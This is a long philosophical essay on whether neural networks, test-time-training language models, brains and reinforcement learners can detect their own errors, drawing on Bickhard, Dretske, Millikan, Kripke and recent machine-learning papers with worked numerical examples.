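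O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes that neurons in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, first settle into a state that reflects a prediction and then into one that reflects what happened. In this mechanism, the error is the difference between the two states, and there are no error units.

The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected in both directions with the visual cortex, is central to the account. Many connections of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas drive the pulvinar toward a prediction. A few very strong connections from lower areas then drive it toward the outcome, in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar neurons show the first pattern and then the second, without subtracting one from the other. Since cortical neurons excite each other in both directions, the change spreads through the cortex, and the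 change in each neuron's activity approximates the error signal that back-propagation would give it.

A synapse could respond to this change through two enzymes that react to the same calcium-driven signal at different speeds. The faster enzyme strengthens the synapse and the slower one weakens it. If activity rises between prediction and outcome, the faster enzyme has the larger effect and the synapse gets stronger, and if activity falls, the synapse gets weaker.

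O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) that tested this rule. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a tissue preparation ten times, for 200 milliseconds each time, using one frequency in the first half and the same or another in the second. A rise from 25 to 50 hertz strengthened the connection, and a fall from 50 to 25 weakened it. Constant stimulation at either frequency caused no net change. The result counts against the older idea that synapses strengthen whenever both neurons are very active, because constant stimulation at 50 hertz produced the most activity but no strengthening. But the experimenters imposed both frequencies, so none of the neurons had predicted anything. The experiment supports the proposed rule for synapses but does not show whether a living cortex supplies them with predictions followed by outcomes.

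O'Reilly also argues against separate error units. They would require the brain to keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate populations of neurons with their own pathways, and he finds no significant evidence of this separation. In the standard version of predictive coding, only errors travel up beyond the first layer, but recordings show that higher areas represent the stimulus itself. He describes his conclusion that no other current theory is sufficient as deliberately provocative.

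If O'Reilly is right, the comparison with the rat becomes stronger, because the mechanism that registers a mismatch is in the synapse that changes. But it also becomes less clear how the rest of the brain can use the error, because no neuron's activity represents it. Synapses change according to the difference between prediction and outcome, while later processing depends on the outcome. Any process that used the size of the error would have to reconstruct it from the change in activity.

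Bickhard objects to this whole family of theories. He holds that the quantities they call errors are only differences, because a difference is an error only if the two things were supposed to match. On his view, a system that settles into a state where these differences are small has not corrected anything. Training also needs a criterion of success. Bickhard argues that, in theories of the brain as a predictor, this criterion can come only from the brain's most general expectations, which the theories have to treat as built in. In *Encultured minds, not error reduction minds*, Mirski, Bickhard and two colleagues (2020) raise a related objection to the free-energy principle, a theory that living things minimise a measure of surprise. They argue that it can't account for norms that emerge from a culture.

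Bickhard is right that subtraction isn't enough for error detection. Two water tanks joined by a pipe reduce the difference between their levels, though neither level was ever wrong. In O'Reilly's cycle, unlike the tanks, the cortex enters a state before an outcome, and the outcome then agrees with that state or doesn't. This is close to Bickhard's own condition for error, that a system fails to reach an internal outcome it had indicated. The main difference is that Bickhard ties the indicated outcome to something the system could do, while O'Reilly's cortex predicts what comes next whether or not the animal acts. An animal that used such predictions to choose its actions would seem to remove this difference. Bickhard could still object that the animal's most general expectations are built in, but that objection is about where the standard came from, and the frog that mistakes a pebble for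 a fly makes an error even though it didn't choose its standard either.

### Networks that train while in use

Some language models compute a loss and change some of their weights as they read. Engineers call this test-time training. It bears directly on the dispute over whether the learner includes its training procedure, because the weight update is part of the forward pass.

In the layers that Sun and colleagues designed, the memory of the text so far is itself a small network f with weights W. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's representation x by three matrices to obtain a key, a value and a query. The small network tries to produce the value from the key, and the loss is the squared distance by which it misses:

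loss = ‖f(key; W) − value‖²

new W = old W − step size × gradient of the loss

output = f(query; new W)

The arithmetic is the same as for the one-weight network. Suppose that f multiplies its input by W, that W is 0.5, and that the current token gives a key of 2 and a value of 3. Given the key, f returns 1, so the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4 and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, W becomes 0.9. If the query is 1, the layer outputs 0.9 instead of the 0.5 it would have output without the update. The layer computed the value of 3 from the token, so nobody outside supplied it.

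Training happens at two levels here. The inner loop changes W during use and starts again with each new text. The outer loop is ordinary training by a harness. It sets everything else, including the matrices that produce keys and values, and so determines what counts as a miss in the inner loop.

Sun and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their models' predictions kept improving further into a 32,000-token text, while those of Mamba, a competing design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens.

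#### The Titans "surprise" rule

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same squared loss and call its gradient "surprise", on the analogy that people remember events that violate their expectations. Their rule adds a decaying trace of earlier surprise, S, and a forgetting rate, α:

new S = η × old S − θ × gradient

new W = (1 − α) × old W + new S

Suppose the old trace is 0.1, with η = 0.5, θ = 0.05 and α = 0.2. For the same token as before, the new trace is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.45, and W becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.85. If a token with the same key and value came again, the small network would return 1.7 and the gradient would be −5.2, so the second occurrence would be less surprising than the first.

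With 760 million parameters, the memory module alone reached a perplexity of 20.04 on a test of Wikipedia text, against 25.21 for a strong version of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. In a harder test, one version of Titans retrieved a piece of information from 16,000 tokens of distracting text 95.2 per cent of the time, while a model with the earlier kind of test-time training never did. Removing the trace of past surprise from a smaller model raised its perplexity from 27.01 to 28.98, and removing the forgetting rate instead raised it to 29.04.

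In Titans, the key and the value both come from the current input, so the memory predicts one representation of that input from another. A large gradient means that the memory didn't fit the input. It doesn't mean that the network had a failed expectation about what comes next, as the word "surprise" suggests.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to rebuild the system without the original code, and their results were mixed. The memory module helped consistently. In a film-recommendation task, a score for ranking the right film highly rose from 0.34 to 0.43. But when they froze the rest of a trained model and updated only the memory on new text, accuracy changed by no more than the fourth decimal place over 50 passes and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts still produced keys and values suited to the old memory. Their models were small and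 their version was light, so the results may not apply to the original. They show that a network can keep reducing an internal loss without getting better at its task.

#### Reversing the sign of the correction

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the internal loss works as an error at all. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, they reversed the inner loop so that each step raised the loss it was supposed to lower. They retrained each model from scratch with the reversed rule, using two published designs across three tasks.

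| Task and measure | Inner loop lowers the loss | Inner loop raises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| Drawing new views of a scene (decibels, higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 |
| Classifying images (accuracy, higher is better) | 79.34% | 79.61% |

They also found that taking more inner steps with a trained model lowered the inner loss but made the model worse at its task. They attribute this to the inner loop being a form of linear attention, a known method for mixing information from earlier tokens. Each update adds the product of a key and a value to a running store. If the sign of the update flips, the outer loop can learn values with the opposite sign, and the store ends up the same.

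This is strong evidence that a component can have a "loss" and a "gradient" without correcting anything, but how far it extends depends on the loss. In the designs that Liu and colleagues tested, the loss is the negative product of output and value. With a single weight W, it is −W × key × value, so for a key of 2 and a value of 3 the gradient is −6 whatever W is. The update is therefore the same size even when the memory already returns the right value.

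The gradient of the squared loss in Titans does contain the difference between output and value, and learning values of the opposite sign would flip only the value term, not the output term. With W at 0.5, a reversed step of the simple rule takes the output from 1 to 0.2, further from the value of 3. Liu and colleagues note that their theorems also cover Titans and expect their findings to carry over, but they didn't test this. The theorems also don't remove the error, since the layer still computes what it adds to its store from the value minus the output.

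#### Learning from the token that actually came next

Tandon and colleagues dropped the keys and values and used the ordinary loss for next-token prediction. As their model processes text, it predicts each next token and takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy between its predictions and the actual tokens. The full version takes one step per batch of about 1,000 tokens and updates only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. It has direct access to about the last 8,000 tokens, and earlier text affects its predictions only through the weights.

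The idea was first tested on a toy network whose only input was the current token. Updating the network during use hardly helped when its starting weights came from ordinary training. When the outer loop instead optimized the starting weights for performance after the updates, the network predicted almost as well as one with access to all the earlier tokens.

At 3 billion parameters, the full model predicted long texts better than a Transformer that attends to every earlier token, and it processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it was worse at recalling details: it retrieved a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the Transformer. Training it on short texts also took 3.4 times as long.

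Later work supports the choice of target. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adapts existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by training chosen layers toward the state that the model computes at the next position. Experiments that changed only the target showed that the improvement came from the next-position target. Not all of these methods have poor recall. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a model that finds a passkey more than 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times as long as those it trained on.

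In the system of Tandon and colleagues, the prediction comes first, the outcome arrives from outside, and the running system compares the two and uses the result to change its later predictions. This is much more than the one-weight network does, and it does not require expanding the learner to include a separate training procedure. But when the model generates text, the outcome no longer comes from outside. After generating a full batch of tokens, the model trains on them too, so the "actual" next token is one that a program drew from the model's own probabilities. The loss measures how unlikely that draw was and cannot show that the generated sentence is false.

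### Objections to the wider boundary

Most networks don't train while in use, so for them the reply still depends on counting an external training harness as part of the learner. One difficulty is that the harness is removable. An engineer can replace the optimizer halfway through training and continue with the same weights, or delete the harness at the end and ship the network, because what the system has learned is stored in the weights.

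Like the harness, the chemistry of plasticity in an animal stays much the same during learning, while the connections store the results. If a drug stopped all plasticity in a trained rat, the rat would still run its maze, and it would still be true that it had learned from its errors. So the fact that the harness can be removed doesn't show that it was never part of the learner. But this reply only supports a claim about the training system during training. It gives no reason to say that the frozen network detects anything after the harness is gone. The toy network of Tandon and colleagues avoids this problem, since without its update rule it can use only the last word.

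Another worry is that if the learner includes whatever the comparison requires, it may also have to include the people who wrote the labels, which is more than defenders of this reply want. A learner made up of a network, a harness and human annotators can detect errors, but only because the annotators can.

A defender can define the learner as the parts that carry out the cycle of output, comparison and change. A stored label is then an input to the cycle, as light is an input to an eye, and the person who wrote the label is no more part of the learner than the sun is part of the eye. Rumelhart and colleagues draw roughly this boundary, since they place whatever produces the input patterns outside the learning system.

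This reply works for stored labels and for next-token prediction. It works less well when people judge a model's responses as it produces them. A rater then compares two responses and picks the better one, so by the defender's rule, either the rater is part of the learner or the learner doesn't make the comparison. Replacing the rater with a reward model would put the comparison back inside the learner, although the reward model would have learned its standard from people's comparisons.

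The hardest objection is that the update gives the one-weight network a new weight but no record of a mistake, so the network can't withdraw its earlier answer or treat it as wrong.

The best answer is that detecting an error doesn't require remembering it. A cyclist who corrects a wobble may forget it a moment later, but the correction still depended on registering it. The training system likewise holds the loss long enough to act on it, which meets the definition of system-detectable error where the error is a mismatch with the target. Some systems also keep a trace, as in the Titans example, where the trace of 0.45 carries over to the next token and affects the next update.

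But the cyclist's correction fixes the current ride, whereas a step of gradient descent changes only what the network will do next time. The trace in Titans doesn't remove this difference, because it affects only later weight changes. Its value is also ambiguous, since 0.45 could come from one large surprise some time ago or a smaller one just now. The predictive coding network is closer to the cyclist, because its errors moved the hidden unit from 1 to 2 while the network was still processing the same input.

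## The view that a network can be wrong without detecting it

An output could be wrong even if nothing detects the error. Many philosophers explain error by history. They hold that a part of a living thing is supposed to do whatever natural selection or learning preserved it for, and that it is in error when it fails to do so, whether or not anything registers the failure. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. A heart that flutters without pumping is failing at its function, though it can't detect the failure.

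On this view, the loss helps determine the network's final weights, and so helps give the network a standard that remains after the harness is removed. The loss doesn't have to detect anything to do this. A frozen network could then misrepresent the world even if nothing inside or outside it registered the error.

### How learning can give a state a job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske begins with states that carry information about something because they are correlated with it, as smoke is with fire. A correlation alone can't be wrong, as the earlier example of the cow and the horse showed. Dretske wants to explain how a state that indicates something could acquire the function of indicating it, because a state can fail to perform its function.

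On this view, learning recruits a state because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them good to eat, and learning connects the visual state to pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would have led to food no more often than pecking at other times, and nothing would have strengthened the connection.

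The state therefore causes pecking now because of what it indicated in the past, and Dretske holds that it has come to represent red pellets. If someone puts a red bead in front of the bird, the same state occurs, but it is false. It is false before the bird bites the bead, and it would be false even if the bird flew away without biting it.

Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is a founding work of this approach, explains what a signal means by looking at whatever uses it. In one example, a beaver slaps the water and other beavers dive. Diving after a slap helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, and a slap without danger is false. Most slaps could even be false, because a needless dive does little harm, while missing a predator can be fatal. What a signal means can therefore differ from what usually causes it.

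In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from feedback within a single lifetime. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, then producing smiles becomes a function of the clapping, regardless of its evolutionary history. The system must also produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions. Shea calls such outcomes task functions. In a reply to critics, he argues that task functions determine which of a system's many outputs can count as successes.

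A simplified version of an example in his book shows how a system that makes comparisons can still miss an error. A cart wanders along a straight track until it reaches a charging point at position 10, and recharging stores 10 in its memory as a target. From then on, the cart drives until its position sensor reads 10. Then a fault makes the sensor read 2 too high, so the cart stops at position 8 and its battery runs down. The reading misrepresents the cart's position, which explains why the cart failed to recharge, but the cart's comparison shows no error because the reading matches the target.

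### Functions in trained networks

Butlin applies Dretske's mechanism to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns each picture a probability for each of 1,000 categories. After some training, a pattern of activity in the network might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause a high probability for "panda". Training tends to preserve the weights that connect this pattern to this output because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin doesn't think this makes AlexNet an agent, but he accepts that its features have functions.

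He describes selection and learning in the same terms. In both, an entity receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs, and feedback determines which of the entity's features persist. In AlexNet, the features are combinations of weights and the feedback comes from the labels. A feature that becomes stable has the function of producing the effect that made it stable.

Gradient descent doesn't fit this description perfectly, because natural selection preserves variants that have already worked, whereas gradient descent calculates a weight that the network has never tried. In the earlier one-weight example, the harness moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 because of the network's error at 0.5, and the network had never succeeded with 0.9. Historical accounts can allow for this by letting near misses count, as Shea does. Once the output reaches the target of 3, the gradient is zero, and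 the weight stays at 1.5 because of the output it produces.

If a network's functions come from its history, freezing the network doesn't remove them. Butlin argues similarly that a reinforcement learner's outputs still count as actions after learning stops, because learning still explains those outputs. By the same reasoning, a frozen classifier keeps its functions and can therefore still be wrong.

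On a historical account, whether a network has made a mistake can depend on what it was trained to do, as the painted face from the earlier discussion shows. Suppose a harness trained a classifier to judge people's ages from photographs. If the classifier labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old", it has failed at the task it was trained for. The autoencoder in the original example was trained only to reconstruct its input. A state that helped it redraw wrinkles did its job when it helped redraw the painted ones, so the autoencoder may have made no mistake on this account either.

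Such accounts also imply that two identical networks can differ in whether they make errors. A network whose random starting weights happened to match AlexNet's trained weights would give the same answers, but without a history of learning it would have no functions to fail at. Butlin similarly accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Critics regard this dependence on history as the main weakness of historical theories, because the networks' different pasts make no difference to what they do now.

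#### Language models and truth

Language models are a harder case because they learn from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states could be about the world. They require that the states carry information about the world and that training favoured them because they carry it. Text can supply this information indirectly, since the people who wrote it deal with the world. In the same way, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have learned of it from others.

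To show that training favours such states for the right reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière separate a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function that prediction serves. Predicting a token correctly is a success within language but sets no standard of truth. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback adds such a standard, because the people who rank responses usually judge them partly by truthfulness. The finished model then has the function of producing factually correct statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They don't claim that the model understands anything or has a conception of truth.

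In a later summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps it predict. Researchers have found states of this kind that affect such models' outputs. On this view, a state that put a piece on the wrong square would be false even if the predicted move was legal.

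Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that an appeal to selection history only adds another description of how representations might relate to things, and that language can produce only concepts about grounding. But according to the theory, the training itself connects the model to the world. The theory's words only describe that process, just as a description of digestion describes what stomachs do.

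A sentence might also be false just because of what its words mean in English. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) asks whether language models meaningfully use the words they produce. If they do, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be false when a model prints it, even if no state inside the model is about Australia. But the sentence would then be false by the standards of English speakers, and explaining the error would not require the model's own training history.

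### Whether a frog can consult its history

Bickhard objects that if a detector's history determines what counts as an error, only someone who knows that history can identify the error. Suppose a frog's fly detector responds to a pebble. On a historical account, the response is a mistake because flies, not pebbles, explain why frogs have the detector. To detect the mistake on this account, the frog would have to know what the detector evolved to respond to and what it is responding to now, and compare the two. But the frog knows nothing about its evolutionary past, and it needs the detector to find out what is in front of it. Bickhard concludes that on such theories no animal or machine could detect its own errors, so nothing could be a representation for the system itself.

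Defenders can grant that the frog has no access to its history and still reject the conclusion. The facts that make a state false can differ from the evidence its owner would use to find out. Kidneys have the function of clearing acid from the blood because earlier kidneys did so. When they fail and acid builds up, the animal breathes faster, and it needs no knowledge of earlier kidneys to do this. Similarly, the frog may detect its error by tasting the pebble it has caught. A man who believes his keys are in the drawer is wrong from the moment someone moves them, even if he never looks.

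Bickhard replies that a system can't learn from an error it can't detect. If the falsehood of the frog's state has no effect on the frog, that falsehood can't explain why the frog later stops snapping at pebbles.

Sensitivity to success seems to be enough to explain simple learning. Suppose that half the specks drifting past a frog are flies and half are seeds, and that its detector responds to 90 per cent of the flies and 30 per cent of the seeds. If the frog snaps whenever the detector responds, and always catches what it snaps at, 75 per cent of its snaps catch a fly. With a different setting, the detector responds to 90 per cent of the flies but only 10 per cent of the seeds, and 90 per cent of the snaps catch a fly. A process that strengthens whatever comes before a meal will favour the second setting. It needs a signal that reliably follows meals, but no access to the frog's ancestry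 or to what the detector represents. The falsehood of some responses still helps explain the learning, because false responses led to fewer meals.

This explanation works less well when an action succeeds despite a false representation or fails despite a true one. A frog that mistakes a beetle for a fly and digests it just as well receives no correction, while one that correctly detects a fly but misses it in the wind may receive an unneeded correction. Sensitivity to success also doesn't explain how a person works out that one particular belief was false and withdraws it. Bickhard's own account is incomplete in the same way, since a failed outcome shows only that at least one presupposition was false.

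His rejoinder therefore shows that a theory of what makes a state false needs a separate account of how a system finds its mistakes, but not that the theory is wrong about what a mistake is. In supervised training, the training harness provides the sensitivity to success, so historical theorists can explain why a network improves without claiming that the network detects anything.

Bickhard accepts functions but rejects the attempt to base them on the past. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) bases them on thermodynamics instead. An atom stays as it is until something hits it with enough energy, whereas a living thing lasts only while its own processes keep it going. For him, functions arise from what such a system does to keep itself going. A frozen network's stored weights are more like the atom, since they last without doing anything. They would have no function of this kind, although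 on a historical account they keep the functions that training gave them.

### One wrong label in ten

Even if training gives a network a function, it isn't obvious which function that is. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of pandas, and 100 of them, chosen at random, are labeled "bear". As with the sorter and its careless tutor, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 for each of the 1,000 photographs.

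Training settles there because the gradients cancel. For the network's "panda" score, the gradient is the probability minus the target. Each of the 900 correctly labelled pictures contributes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, for a total of −90, which pushes the score up. Each of the 100 mislabelled pictures contributes 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, for a total of +90, which pushes the score down, away from the correct answer. If the network gives the remaining 0.1 to "bear", its loss is about 0.11 on a correctly labelled picture and 2.30 on a mislabelled one. The harness therefore assigns the highest losses to the mislabelled pictures, on which the network's preferred answer is true.

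Whether the network is wrong about those 100 pictures depends on its function. Its most probable answer is "panda" for all 1,000 pictures. If its function is to match the labels, it fails on 100 of them, but if its function is to track pandas, it fails on none. Its function could also be to reproduce the proportions of the labels. Then the probability of 0.9 it gives "panda" is exactly right, and 0.99 would be worse, even though every picture shows a panda.

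When labelling mistakes are random, nothing in a picture reveals that its label is wrong, so the network can match new labels most often by recognising pandas. But the network can learn to repeat mistakes that follow a pattern. If the labellers also called every panda photographed in snow a bear, a network that learned to do the same would match their labels but misidentify those pandas.

| Photograph | Label | Network's answer | If the function is to match labels | If the function is to track pandas |
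|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, correctly labelled | Panda | Panda | Right | Right |
| Panda, randomly mislabelled | Bear | Panda | Wrong | Right |
| Panda in snow | Bear | Bear | Right | Wrong |

The pandas in snow are a problem for the view that training gave the network the function of tracking pandas. The network's response of calling them bears persists because it matched the labels, and nothing in training favoured the true answer. On Butlin's rule that a feature's function is to bring about the effect that made it stable, the network is performing its function when it calls these pandas bears. The people who hired the labellers wanted them to record what the pictures showed, but that purpose never affected the weights.

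Biological functions can be just as hard to determine. Flies, food and small dark moving things occurred together in the frog's past, and philosophers have long disagreed about which of them its detector represents. Millikan says food, because the frog's digestion benefits from a snap only if the snap brings in food. On her approach, what the classifier's output represents depends on what uses it. During training, only the harness uses the output, and the harness needs it to match the label. If the staff of a wildlife survey later use the network to count pandas, and discard networks that count badly, then tracking pandas begins to explain why this one is still in use.

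A language model can also predict its training text correctly and be wrong about the world, as when a training document names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Human feedback favours true answers only to the extent that the raters believe them. Suppose raters choose a true answer over a false one nine times in ten. The usual kind of reward model treats a gap of r between two scores as a probability of 1/(1 + e^−r) that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so it learns a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the true answer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward the higher-scoring answer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Unlike the classifier's training, this process does not favour stopping at a probability of 0.9.

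Random mistakes by raters can therefore do less damage than random mistakes in labels. But if most raters share a misconception, training favours the falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion that the model has the function of stating truths is most convincing where raters can tell what is true. Where they can't, the model's training history supports only the claim that it has the function of giving answers that raters accept. This is close to what Bickhard and Terveen said about learning to satisfy a tutor.

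### Designers, users and malfunctioning machines

A broader view is that any standard of error for a machine belongs to the people who design or use it. A reader commenting below Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary points out that people also tune ordinary industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. In both cases, the reader says, a human judges the success.

Saul Kripke argues in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. Suppose an adding machine gives a wrong sum because a wire melts or a gear slips. The physical machine is only doing what its parts cause it to do, so Kripke says that it malfunctions relative to the program its designer intended. If another designer had wanted to make use of the melting wire, the same machine would be working perfectly for that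 designer.

John Searle makes a similar claim about functions in general. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he accepts that hearts cause blood to circulate whatever anyone thinks, but he holds that calling this their function adds a value, such as survival, which comes from observers. He argues that if people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better.

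A historical theorist can answer that animals still have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, whatever anyone values. Searle could accept this but deny that it makes any heart correct or defective. They would then disagree about whether a standard can consist of facts about the past.

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), a reply to Kripke, Millikan argues that a system can be wrong without detecting it. A male hoverfly chases a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Countless rules fit every turn that hoverflies have made, including rules that give different turns in conditions no hoverfly has met. Millikan argues that only one of these rules explains why the turns led to mating. A male that turns the wrong way breaks that rule, even though nobody designed him and he doesn't know the rule.

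Training can also give a network a standard that conflicts with its designers' intentions. Suppose a clerical error swaps the labels "panda" and "bear" throughout the training files, so the network learns to call every panda a bear. Its designers would say that it is always wrong about pandas, but it is doing what its training shaped it to do. The historical standard is therefore different from the designers' intentions. A follower of Kripke could answer that only those intentions make the swap an error. That seems right, but the swapped labels still explain why the network has its weights.

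Dretske's view of machines was closer to Kripke's and Searle's than his theory would suggest. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in networks in *Explaining Behavior*.

Kripke's argument about machines also bears on people. He raises it while discussing a sceptic who asks what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", given that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If the physical facts about an adding machine can't set a standard of correctness for it, the physical facts about a brain may not either. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that machines can have errors of their own must therefore explain what people have that machines lack. Searle's answer is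 that brains produce thoughts whose meaning doesn't depend on any observer, and that running a program isn't enough to produce them.

Bickhard agrees with Searle that a designer's or user's standard doesn't give a system representations of its own. But he applies the same criterion to animals and machines. So if a robot predicts that closing its hand around a cup will produce a firm grip, and the cup slips, the robot is wrong by its own standard. If the robot must also maintain itself, as his later work on function suggests, most present robots would fail the criterion, but a self-maintaining one could meet it.

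On Kripke's view, a cup slipping from a robot's grip is a malfunction only if the designer intended the robot to hold the cup, and giving the robot more sensors wouldn't change this. A historical theorist would ask how the robot came to expect its grip to hold. If it learned this from earlier successful grips, its expectation was false when the cup slipped, even if the robot couldn't detect the slip.

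## Reinforcement learners and the errors they compute from their own predictions

A robot can detect that it has lost its grip on a cup only if it has kept its earlier prediction and compares it with what happened. Many reinforcement learners make a similar comparison at every step. They predict how much reward is still to come, act, and then use the reward they receive and their next prediction to correct the earlier one. Because nobody gives them the right answer for each output, they are the strongest candidates in ordinary machine learning for systems that detect their own errors.

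### A prediction corrected by a later one

A reinforcement learner, or agent, is always in some state, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent would collect on average from that state onward if it kept acting as it does now. The agent isn't given this value, so it stores an estimate, V(s), for each state s.

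In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which improves these estimates while the task is still going on. When the agent leaves state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the method computes the temporal-difference error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Setting it to 1 removes the discount. The method then moves the earlier estimate part of the way toward the newer one:

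new V(s) = old V(s) + α × δ

Here α is the step size. The error concerns the estimate for s, but the agent can compute it only after reaching s′.

In one example task, state A always leads to state B, and B always leads to the end with a reward of 1. There is no discount, the step size is 0.5, and all value estimates start at 0. The true value of both A and B is 1, and the end has a value of 0 because no reward follows it.

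| Episode | Error on moving from A to B | New V(A) | Error on moving from B to the end | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

In the first episode, the agent predicts no reward in either A or B, so moving from A to B produces no error. Only the reward at the end does. In the second episode, the move from A to B produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 although no reward arrives, because the agent predicted no reward in A and now predicts 0.5 in B. It then raises its estimate for A to 0.25. It would have learned this about A even if the task had stopped before the final reward.

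A simpler method is to wait until each episode ends and compare each estimate with the reward that followed. This would have raised V(A) to 0.5 after the first episode, so temporal-difference learning isn't always faster. If the estimates stay fixed during an undiscounted episode, the temporal-difference errors add up to the error the agent would have found by waiting, which is the total reward minus the first estimate. In the second episode, the errors are 0.5 and 0.5, and their sum equals the total reward of 1 minus the initial V(A) of 0.

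### Actors and critics

Some agents estimate a value for each action in each state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In actor-critic learning, a component called the actor gives each action a probability, and another called the critic estimates values. The learning rule uses each temporal-difference error both to correct the critic's estimate and to adjust the probability of the action just taken, raising it if the error is positive and lowering it if negative.

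For example, suppose the actor can go left or right from A and has a preference of 0 for each, so each has a probability of 0.5. It goes right and arrives in B. The estimates are the same as at the start of the second episode, so the error is 0.5. A common rule raises the preference for the chosen action by the step size multiplied by the error and by the probability of not choosing that action. With a step size of 1, the preference for going right rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule lowers the preference for going left by the same amount, and the probability of going right rises to about 0.62.

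The agent is now more likely to repeat a move that earned no reward, because the move led to a state from which the agent predicts one. If V(A) had already been 0.5, the error would have been 0 and the actor would not have changed. The actor therefore changes when an action turns out better or worse than the critic predicted.

### Agents and classifiers

Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents in a philosophical sense and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. One of his examples is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. Unlike the image classifier AlexNet, DQN never received the correct answer, and each of its moves affected what appeared on the screen next.

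DQN also learned from temporal-difference errors, which pass credit for a reward back through the moves that led to it. It could therefore learn to make moves that scored nothing themselves but led to a high score later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process with this sensitivity.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and holds that agents can act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. One such algorithm, R-Max, keeps a table of the predicted state and reward after each action. It computes the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

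But Butlin's distinction depends on whether a system learned its outputs for the sake of their later effects, not on whether it computes its own prediction errors. The case for error detection therefore needs another basis. A program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines can predict each machine's payout and subtract the prediction from what it receives, but Butlin says that such programs are generally not agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. He does count a program as an agent if it plays whole games, records the total reward that followed each action and averages the totals, even though it never compares one prediction with the next. He also denies that a network becomes an agent by learning from labelled examples to copy all of DQN's moves.

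Bickhard's account of error requires an indicated internal outcome that the system fails to reach. An agent's value estimate for a state indicates such an outcome, namely that the reward and the next value estimate will add up to a certain total. If they add up to a different total, the difference changes the agent's later processing, with no need for an outside observer.

However, a value estimate indicates only a number. Suppose that B and another state, C, both have estimates of 0.5, and an action that has always led from A to B leads to C for the first time. The error is the same as if the agent had reached B, even though it had no reason to expect C. The frog in Bickhard's example makes a more specific link, between flicking its tongue and a particular state that follows eating. R-Max is closer to the frog because its table records which state should come next.

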